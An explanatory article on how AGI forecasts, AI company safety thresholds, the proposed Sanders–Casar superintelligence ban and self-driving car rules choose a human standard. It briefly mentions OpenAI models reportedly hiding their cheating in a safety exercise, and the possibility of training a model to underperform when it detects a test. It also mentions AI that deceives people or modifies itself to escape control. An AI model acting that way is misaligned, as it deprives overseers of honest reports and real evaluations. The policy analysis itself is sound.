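Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The two descriptions overlap heavily, and neither specifies which humans the machines are compared with.

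The two 2026 milestones differ in almost every respect:

| | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | AI Futures Project: TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90th-percentile professionals, as they performed in 2025 | Top human experts |
| Work | At least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Resources | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
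| Assumption | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecast | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Made in | April and May 2026 | November 2026 |

The second forecast is much earlier even though it sets the higher human standard, so the choice of people can't explain the gap. If the institute's panel had used the top-expert standard, its dates would probably have been later and the gap wider. The gap must come from the other differences and from the forecasters' beliefs about the speed of progress.

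Two AGI forecasts are comparable only if they refer to the same people, the same tasks and the same share of those tasks. Their limits on cost and preparation and their assumptions about a slowdown must also match. They must be about the same event, since a company could have a system in its laboratory years before a panel agreed that it was AGI. A median date also can't be compared directly with the probability of success by a fixed deadline.

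Forecasters could isolate the effect of the human standard by giving separate dates for the median, 90th-percentile and best professional, using the same tasks and assumptions for each.

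## Which human standard do company policies and bills set?

A vague human standard makes forecasts hard to compare, and in a rule it can leave developers unsure whether their system is legal. Several AI companies and some members of the US Congress have written rules in which an AI capability triggers an obligation, such as stronger safeguards, a pause or a ban. Many of these triggers compare AI with people. Their effect depends on which people they refer to, who judges whether an AI has reached the threshold, and what must happen when it does.

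### Anthropic's research threshold

AI companies pay special attention to AI that can do AI research, because it could speed up its own improvement and bring other dangers closer. Anthropic has a threshold for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund quote the lower level as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in how fast AI systems improve.

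"Entry-level" may be a high standard at Anthropic, because the company can pick its recruits from many strong applicants. A new researcher there may be better than an experienced one elsewhere. The word "fully" makes the standard stricter still, because the AI must be able to do every part of the job. An AI that can write a junior researcher's code but can't tell when an experiment has gone wrong would not meet it. Epoch AI found gaps of this kind in November 2026, when no model met its employee standard on any task, though those tasks came from Epoch's own work.

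On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the level, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model that pursues goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

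Two weeks later the company replaced both levels with one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". Anthropic's working test is whether a model could make as much AI progress in one year as the field made in two between 2018 and 2024. Williams and Freund point out that the company had previously used the same test for the higher of its two levels. In effect, Anthropic dropped the comparison with a junior researcher and kept the one with the whole field's past progress.

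Some readers took the new test to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall. The difference can be large, because research also needs computing power. Suppose, as a simple model, that progress depends equally on both:

rate of progress = √(researchers' output × computing power)

If AI doubles the researchers' output and computing power stays the same, progress is only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Two years of progress then take about 17 months. To fit them into 12 months, AI would have to quadruple the researchers' output.

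A recent estimate shows how hard Anthropic's test is to apply. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI caused 60% of the increase, progress without it would have been 1.4 times the earlier pace, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.4, or 1.43. That is too little to meet the test if a model has to double the pace by itself. But the test's baseline is the pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress in METR's comparison period was already faster than that, the current pace is more than twice the baseline. METR's figure also covers only well-specified tasks, while the test concerns capabilities overall.

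Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine this. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers. Williams and Freund nevertheless say Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

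Under version 3.0, Anthropic also no longer promises to make an affirmative case when a model reaches the research threshold. It promises instead to pursue a list of safety goals, such as logging all critical AI-development work, and to publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its AI won't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone.

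Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring it could have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any subjective standard with severe consequences has this weakness. Milder consequences reduce the temptation, but they also make the threshold less useful as a protection.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

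The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the company can sustain that pace for several months.

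OpenAI's "High" threshold may be easier to reach than Anthropic's old one, even though a mid-career engineer is more experienced than an entry-level researcher. OpenAI's threshold describes an assistant, which works for someone who sets the tasks and can catch mistakes. Anthropic's required an AI to fully automate the job, so it would have to manage without that person. The "superhuman" research scientist is less clear, because "superhuman" could mean better than OpenAI's typical scientist, its best one, or any scientist alive.

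OpenAI's speed-based alternative avoids this problem, but it sets a different threshold from Anthropic's. If progress in 2024 was about as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024, an AI that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses both people and past progress as standards. One threshold is met when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another is met when AI can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. If Google had 50 such teams and an AI could replace five of them, it would meet the threshold on the first reading but fall far short on the second.

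| Threshold | Compared with people | Compared with past progress | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower level | One entry-level Anthropic researcher | None | Affirmative case on the risks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Large, top-tier research teams | Twice the pace of 2018–2024 | Safety goals and reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | None | Stronger security |
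| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Five times the pace of 2024 | Halt to development until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | Substantially above historical rates | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team that improves AI | None | Stronger security |

None of these thresholds uses a percentile or a tested sample of people. To apply the human comparisons, a company would have to know what its researchers can do without AI, which gets harder to measure as they rely on it more. OpenAI deals with this by fixing its comparison at 2024, but nobody can run new tests on researchers as they were that year.

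### The person who gets help

Company policies on weapons instead set thresholds by whom the AI could help. One threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers AI that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that can significantly help more capable groups, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the wording on new weapons in May.

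Here evaluators need to find out how much more the people in the rule can do with the AI than without it, so the AI doesn't have to be as good as they are. Choosing a less skilled group usually makes a standard easier for an AI to meet, because matching a graduate takes less ability than matching an expert. Under this test it can make the standard harder to meet, because getting a graduate all the way to a finished weapon takes more ability than helping an expert build one. Suppose a project has ten difficult steps, and a graduate can manage four and an expert nine. An AI that supplies one missing step enables the expert to finish but leaves the graduate five steps short.

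### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Company policies are voluntary and companies can rewrite them, but a law would apply to every developer, so unclear wording in it would have wider effects. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

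The sponsors have described the AI they want to ban in several ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and includes any system that people could easily modify to reach that level. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes a post by Sanders about "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

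The bill text came out on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti's report uses the phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses "exceeds human cognition across domains". None of the three reports mentions a reference population, a percentile or a test.

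| Description | Does a tie with people count? | Which people? | How many tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary | Yes | Unspecified | A broad range |
| Press release | No | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Sanders's post | No | Everyone, including the best | Unspecified |
| Bill text, as Stan describes it | No | Unspecified | Most |

The word "match" could determine which systems the ban covers. The AI systems with perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad matched the best contestants but could not exceed them. The word also brings the ban close to what most people call AGI, whereas superintelligence, as Roll Call notes, usually means AI that surpasses even an AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he is right, the summary's wording might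 cover a product already on sale.

The bill's second definition of superintelligence doesn't require any comparison with people. It covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or, in the later version, its destruction. This is closer to the harm the sponsors want to prevent, but no evaluator can test for that ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from performance on safer tasks.

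### Would the ban cover existing systems?

The results below, all from 2026, show how much depends on the choice of people.

| Test and AI system | Typical person | Top tenth | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming olympiad, Nvidia's system | AI ahead | AI ahead | AI ahead of every contestant |
| Mathematical olympiad, two Chinese companies' systems | AI ahead | AI ahead | Level |
| Forecasting, Cassi AI's system | AI ahead of the public | Level with superforecasters, though some dispute it | Unknown |
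| Very hard diagnosis cases, Microsoft's system | AI ahead of the average generalist | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra | AI ahead of the median finisher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 | AI behind the professional on most projects | AI behind | AI behind |

"Typical person" has a different meaning in almost every row. It refers to school pupils who qualified for a national team, members of the public, doctors or paid freelancers. A court would have to decide which kind of group the law means before it could use any of these results. The possible readings lead to very different conclusions about the leading general-purpose models:

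| Reading of "human" | Likely position of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Almost certainly inside the ban |
| 90th percentile of all adults | Probably inside |
| Median skilled person in each field | Arguable |
| 90th percentile of skilled people in each field | Probably outside |
| Best human in each field | Outside |

Raising the standard from the median adult to the 90th percentile of all adults changes little for specialist work. Fewer than one adult in ten can read a chest X-ray, write a working program or troubleshoot a virology experiment, so the adult at the 90th percentile can't do these things either. The higher percentile matters mainly for skills that most people have, such as following a conversation or planning a trip. For specialist work, comparing AI with skilled adults, such as radiologists and programmers, instead of all adults raises the standard much more.

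If the standard were skilled people, whether AI meets it would depend on the tasks. AI is ahead of typical specialists on many tests with definite answers, but its work lost to the professional's in 58.7% of the freelance projects. "A broad range" of tasks could mean a few dozen varied ones, and a model might meet the standard on those while still falling short on thousands of others. "Most" tasks is more exact, but only if there is a list of tasks to count, and researchers who define AGI have not agreed on one.

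The ban would also apply to each system separately, and no single system produced all the results in the table. The fact that Microsoft's system diagnoses diseases well could not make Nvidia's programming system illegal. However, the summary's wording on easy modification could extend the ban to systems that fall short of the standard as sold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another, and a prosecutor could reasonably call switching that software an easy modification.

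Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A developer's lawyers would therefore argue for the best-human reading, and could cite Sanders's own phrase "smarter than any human". Prosecutors could reply that this reading would permit almost everything the sponsors set out to stop.

### Six warning signs

Whether the bill bans existing models may not depend on how they compare with people, because it also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, in an opinion piece against the bill, reports six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and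 a system modifying its own functions.

Most of these traits have no human standard. A system that deceives people has the trait even if it lies less skillfully than the average adult. Axios reports that OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating during a safety exercise, so at least one company has probably had a system with this trait.

The bill's research trait resembles Anthropic's threshold but is broader. AI meets Anthropic's threshold only if it can "fully" automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams. The bill's wording omits "fully" and doesn't mention teams, so an AI that automates the work of one junior researcher might qualify. Anthropic's policy would require the company to pursue safety goals and publish its reasoning, while the bill would make it illegal to develop or even possess the system.

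Reason argues that the bill would cover current AI systems by its sponsors' own account. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies' current systems have two of the banned traits. This is a strong reading of the sponsors' words, but a court would look at what a particular system can do and wouldn't have to accept a press release as evidence.

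In an interview released on 11 November, Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Such a law could leave out the general comparison with human intelligence. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses only once and doesn't define.

### Broad wording and exact wording

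The sponsors have good reasons to avoid an exact percentile. If Congress banned AI above the 90th percentile of professionals on 50 listed tests, a company could leave its model weak on a few of them and stay legal. It could also train the model to do badly when it detects a test, or recruit exceptional people for the human sample to raise the threshold. Developers might split one system into several, each below the limit. Broad wording makes these tactics harder, and Congress wouldn't need to amend the law whenever a test becomes too easy. If superintelligence could do irreversible damage, acting too late would also be worse than acting too early.

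The sponsors propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. An engineer can't easily judge the risk of creating an illegal system without knowing whether the law's standard is the median adult or the best specialist.

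Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but calls the permanent ban "too broad" and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He was responding to the sponsors' first proposal on the day of the announcement. He also warns that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". For example, an official could apply the median-adult reading to a disfavoured company and the best-human reading to a favoured one.

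Congress could meet both objections without writing a percentile into the law. After the pause, according to Stan, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The department could use this process to publish the reference population, the tasks and the statistic, and update them when companies find a way around them. Developers could then get an answer before they risked prison. Broad wording is much easier to defend when it describes what a regulator should examine than when it defines a crime.

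### Rules with no human standard

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill uses a different kind of trigger. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or individual calculations. A common estimate of this number for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the pause would cover that model. A developer can calculate this before training starts, without testing anyone.

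An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), relies even more on computing power. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, summarises the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, perform at a "superhuman" level across domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control. The summary does not specify which humans "superhuman" is measured against, either.

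In S. 2938, however, no prison sentence depends on the meaning of "superhuman". Developers have duties only if they use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the 200-billion-parameter model would be exempt. Those above the limit must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence and recommend further rules, so officials could start with an imprecise idea of "superhuman" and refine it as results came in.

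Some rules avoid measuring AI altogether. Sanders's separate *AI Data Center Moratorium* bill defines an AI data centre by its "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items", which an inspector can check far more easily than a claim about human cognition.

Marcus prefers to compare AI systems with each other, and quotes wording by Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they can control such systems. Regulators would have to compare AI systems, which is usually easier than finding a representative sample of people, but they would still have to decide how far below the frontier a system must be.

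A limit on computing power measures what went into a system, not what the system can do. If reaching the same ability takes a third as much computing power as the year before, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both bills' limits. S. 2938 would partly allow for this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose another definition of advanced AI for Congress to approve. Changes after training are harder to catch. For example, the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games would not change a count of its training operations.

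## Which driver must a self-driving car match?

Lawmakers who regulate self-driving cars have had to choose a reference person, which the sponsors of the superintelligence bills did not do. In Britain and at the United Nations, they chose a "careful and competent" driver rather than the average driver or the best one. The UN also defined that driver with a set of numbers. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares its cars with the average driver for one purpose and with an always attentive driver for another.

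### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British transport secretary can authorise vehicles to drive themselves on public roads. A published set of safety principles guides these decisions. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

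Matching a careful driver and making the roads safer are different aims, because the effect on safety depends on which drivers the car replaces. If self-driving taxis mainly replace careful professional drivers, a taxi that matches a careful driver makes the roads no safer. If they mainly carry people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, even a taxi no better than the average driver would prevent crashes.

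The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, recounts how the standard came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

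Everyone who replied wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Commissions therefore recommended that the transport secretary set the standard. The government at the time proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

The draft principles of June 2026 keep careful and competent driving as the minimum standard. The department argues that this is stricter than the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one. When officials asked what driving *better* than careful and competent would look like, many of the answers just described careful and competent driving. A higher standard could also add to the requirements in UN rules and delay the cars' arrival.

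In a companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department summarised 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents thought the standard was too low, because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths and because machines don't get tired or look at their phones. They also expected the public to forgive a machine less readily than a person. Others thought the standard was realistic and warned that a stricter one would raise costs and slow deployment.

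Much of this disagreement is about how much harm delay causes. Suppose one standard admits cars in 2027 that crash half as often as the drivers they replace, while a stricter one admits cars in 2030 that crash a quarter as often. If the number of cars is the same and constant under both, the stricter standard doesn't catch up in total crashes prevented until 2036. The example assumes that the cars admitted early never improve, which favours the stricter standard. But it leaves out public trust, which a few bad crashes in the early years could damage.

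### Why Britain set no percentile

Respondents also suggested numerical targets, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or safety similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department decided against such targets because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet them.

In the US cities where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving *m* million miles without such a crash would be e<sup>−0.21*m*</sup>, which falls below 5% at about 14 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to provide good evidence that it is better than average. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, showing that a fleet is better than them would take about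 28 million miles without a serious crash.

The department instead describes careful and competent driving as behaviour that officials can test before a car goes on sale. The ten draft principles cover skills such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Under the tenth, any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

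"Careful and competent" is still vague, as participants pointed out in research workshops commissioned by the department. One participant suggested using the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane-keeping, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

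### A driver made of numbers

The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts the forum where governments agree on international vehicle rules. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. The regulation distinguishes between dangerous situations that a competent and careful driver could and could not prevent. It offers two mathematical models of such a driver to tell the two apart.

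The first model can only brake. When a car in the next lane cuts in, the model works as follows:

1. It notices the car once the car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the two vehicles are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, a loss of about 7.6 metres per second every second.

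Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) and the car cutting in at 54 km/h (15 metres per second). The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second until the self-driving car brakes. Here is what the model driver would do in its place:

| Time since the other car left its normal path | Model driver | Gap lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | Judges the risk | 4 m |
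| 0.4 to 1.15 s | Prepares to brake | 11.5 m |
| 1.15 to 1.75 s | Brakes harder and harder | 17 m |
| 1.75 to 2.8 s | Brakes fully until the speeds match | 21 m |

If the gap was 25 metres at the start, the model driver stops closing in with 4 metres to spare, so the self-driving car must avoid the crash too. If it was 18 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 24 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable. (The example leaves out a slightly harder braking value that the regulation allows once the cars fully overlap.)

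In this example, each extra tenth of a second before braking moves the line by one metre. Some respondents to the British call for evidence said that courts accept 1.6 seconds as a reasonable reaction time for a human driver. Using 1.6 seconds instead of 1.15 would put the line at about 25.5 metres, so a self-driving car could crash in more situations without breaking the rule.

The second model brakes in proportion to the danger it predicts. It has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared while the risk is moderate and up to 6 when a crash is close. Very small movements can trigger braking. Suppose the gap in the example is 60 metres, each car is 4.5 metres long and their sides are 1.7 metres apart. Under the regulation's formulas, a sideways drift of 25 centimetres per second makes the model brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared, even though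 the cars are six seconds apart.

### Do the models drive like careful people?

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, recorded in an American study of more than 3,000 volunteers in their own daily driving. In each case another car had cut in and the volunteer had avoided it by braking. They reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the volunteer's reaction and let each model drive instead.

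| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the real driver | Later in 27 | Earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. Ordinary people prevented all 24, but the first model failed to prevent three. It waits the same time before reacting however fast the other car swerves, and all three crashes involved a fast swerve. The second model once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

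The volunteers' record is perfect partly because the study used near-crashes and left out crashes. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Excluding distracted drivers also makes the volunteers look better, but two thirds of them were under 35, an age group with less experience. Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers than to careful and competent ones. If so, the first model sets a lower standard than its name suggests. In the worked example, a driver who braked just as hard but half a second sooner would avoid a crash at any gap above 16 metres, while the regulation would excuse a self-driving car for crashing at 18 metres.

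An overcautious model causes the opposite problem. It may brake early for a harmless drift and so avoid a sudden swerve that no real driver could. The regulation would then require more than a careful person can do.

### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, along with a parallel global technical regulation. The British government expected Regulation 185 to come into force in early 2027.

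The draft that the Department for Transport quotes still requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but it uses this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global technical regulation sets no single pass-or-fail performance figure. A safety case can cover far more situations than three braking scenarios, but two authorities could more easily disagree about whether the same car passes.

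### Waymo and the average driver

Waymo publishes how often its cars crash compared with human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or going to pick them up. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average local drivers had covered the same distance. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact.

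| Crashes involving | Average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It could not adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

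The human rate for injury crashes also depends on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of them. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The comparison for serious injuries uses no such correction, but it rests on only three Waymo crashes. A fourth would lower the reduction to 93%.

Waymo chose the average driver because it wanted to know how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are. For that purpose the drunk and distracted drivers belong in the benchmark, since they are on the roads too. But they make it easier to beat. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cover the other 10% and have ten:

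average rate = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles

Most drivers would be safer driving themselves than riding in a self-driving car that has 1.5 crashes per million miles. The car would crash 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one.

Waymo's lead over the average driver is probably too large to be explained by a minority of dangerous drivers raising the average crash rate. If careful drivers covered 90% of the miles and were 85% safer than average, the low end of Waymo's interval for serious crashes, the other drivers would have to be about 57 times as dangerous as the careful ones. But part of the lead may come from the vehicles, because the average human drives an older car with fewer safety features.

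### Waymo and the attentive driver

Waymo's other benchmark is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), NIEON can steer as well as brake, unlike the UN's two models.

Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against NIEON, its model of an attentive driver. It puts both through the same dangerous situations, all started by someone else, and compares how many collisions and injuries each avoids. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers fitted the model's reaction times to those of real people who had their eyes on the road. They can make the model react faster or slower, which is similar to choosing a different percentile of attentive drivers. They chose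 slower reactions for conflicts with other vehicles than for conflicts with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, so the test is stricter where people have less protection.

The 95% has no NIEON equivalent. To calculate a crash rate, Waymo would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive, and nobody records that. The 271.3 million miles therefore provide direct evidence only of how Waymo compares with the average driver.

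Even a perfect NIEON score would measure only part of careful driving. The model applies once a conflict has begun, but a careful driver may have avoided the conflict by slowing down earlier near a school.

### What could carry over to general AI?

A written model of the reference person would be useful outside driving too. The UN's model driver always reacts in 1.15 seconds, so laboratories don't have to recruit a sample of drivers, and the baseline can't shift as people change. Because the model's numbers are public, Olleja and colleagues could check them against real drivers and show where they were wrong. Nobody could check the "mid-career engineer" or "entry-level researcher" in company policies this way. Those thresholds would be easier to apply if the companies wrote down which tasks each of these people completes, how fast and with how many mistakes.

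Regulators of general AI could also copy these standards by specifying a person's condition as well as their skill. A sober, attentive driver is a different benchmark from a typical driver on a typical day, just as a rested, motivated expert is from a bored study participant.

Even for the single task of driving, the UN's first model performed poorly in one of the three situations it covers. A model of a competent lawyer or programmer would need to cover thousands of situations. Driving also has an obvious measure of failure, crashes, and a long record of them. American police reported about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, and officials estimate that people drove 3.2 trillion miles that year. Most office work has no comparable count of serious mistakes or of the total work done.

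## How does the human standard change when a trigger fires?

A self-driving car has to match a careful driver before it may carry passengers, so a higher human standard makes that rule stricter. Triggers for general AI, many of which are what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", usually become more lenient when the human standard rises, because the developer can continue for longer before it has to act. How much longer depends on how fast AI improves.

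### A simple timing model

If an AI starts at the human median on a task and improves by *r* standard deviations (SD) a year, a trigger set *b* SD above the median fires after *b*/*r* years. The delay between any two baselines is calculated the same way.

| Baseline | Height above the median | AI gains 2 SD a year | AI gains 0.2 SD a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 years | 0 years |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 SD | 0.64 years | 6.4 years |
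| 99th percentile | 2.33 SD | 1.16 years | 11.6 years |
| Expected best of 1,000 people | 3.24 SD | 1.62 years | 16.2 years |

At the fast pace, AI passes all four baselines within 20 months, which is less time than it takes to enact many laws. At the slow pace, the choice of baseline can shift the trigger date by 16 years.

A baseline that comes from a sample of people also has a sampling error, and dividing that error by *r* gives the typical error in the date:

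| Baseline | Sampling error | Error in the date at 2 SD a year | Error in the date at 0.2 SD a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 100 people | 0.125 SD | 3 weeks | 7.5 months |
| 90th percentile of 100 people | 0.17 SD | 1 month | 10 months |
| Best of 1,000 people | 0.35 SD | 2 months | 21 months |
| Best of 10 people | 0.59 SD | 3.5 months | 3 years |

In 95% of samples of ten people, the best person is between 0.5 and 2.8 SD above the population median. A best-of-ten trigger could therefore fire 3 to 17 months after AI passes the median at the fast pace, or 2.5 to 14 years after at the slow pace.

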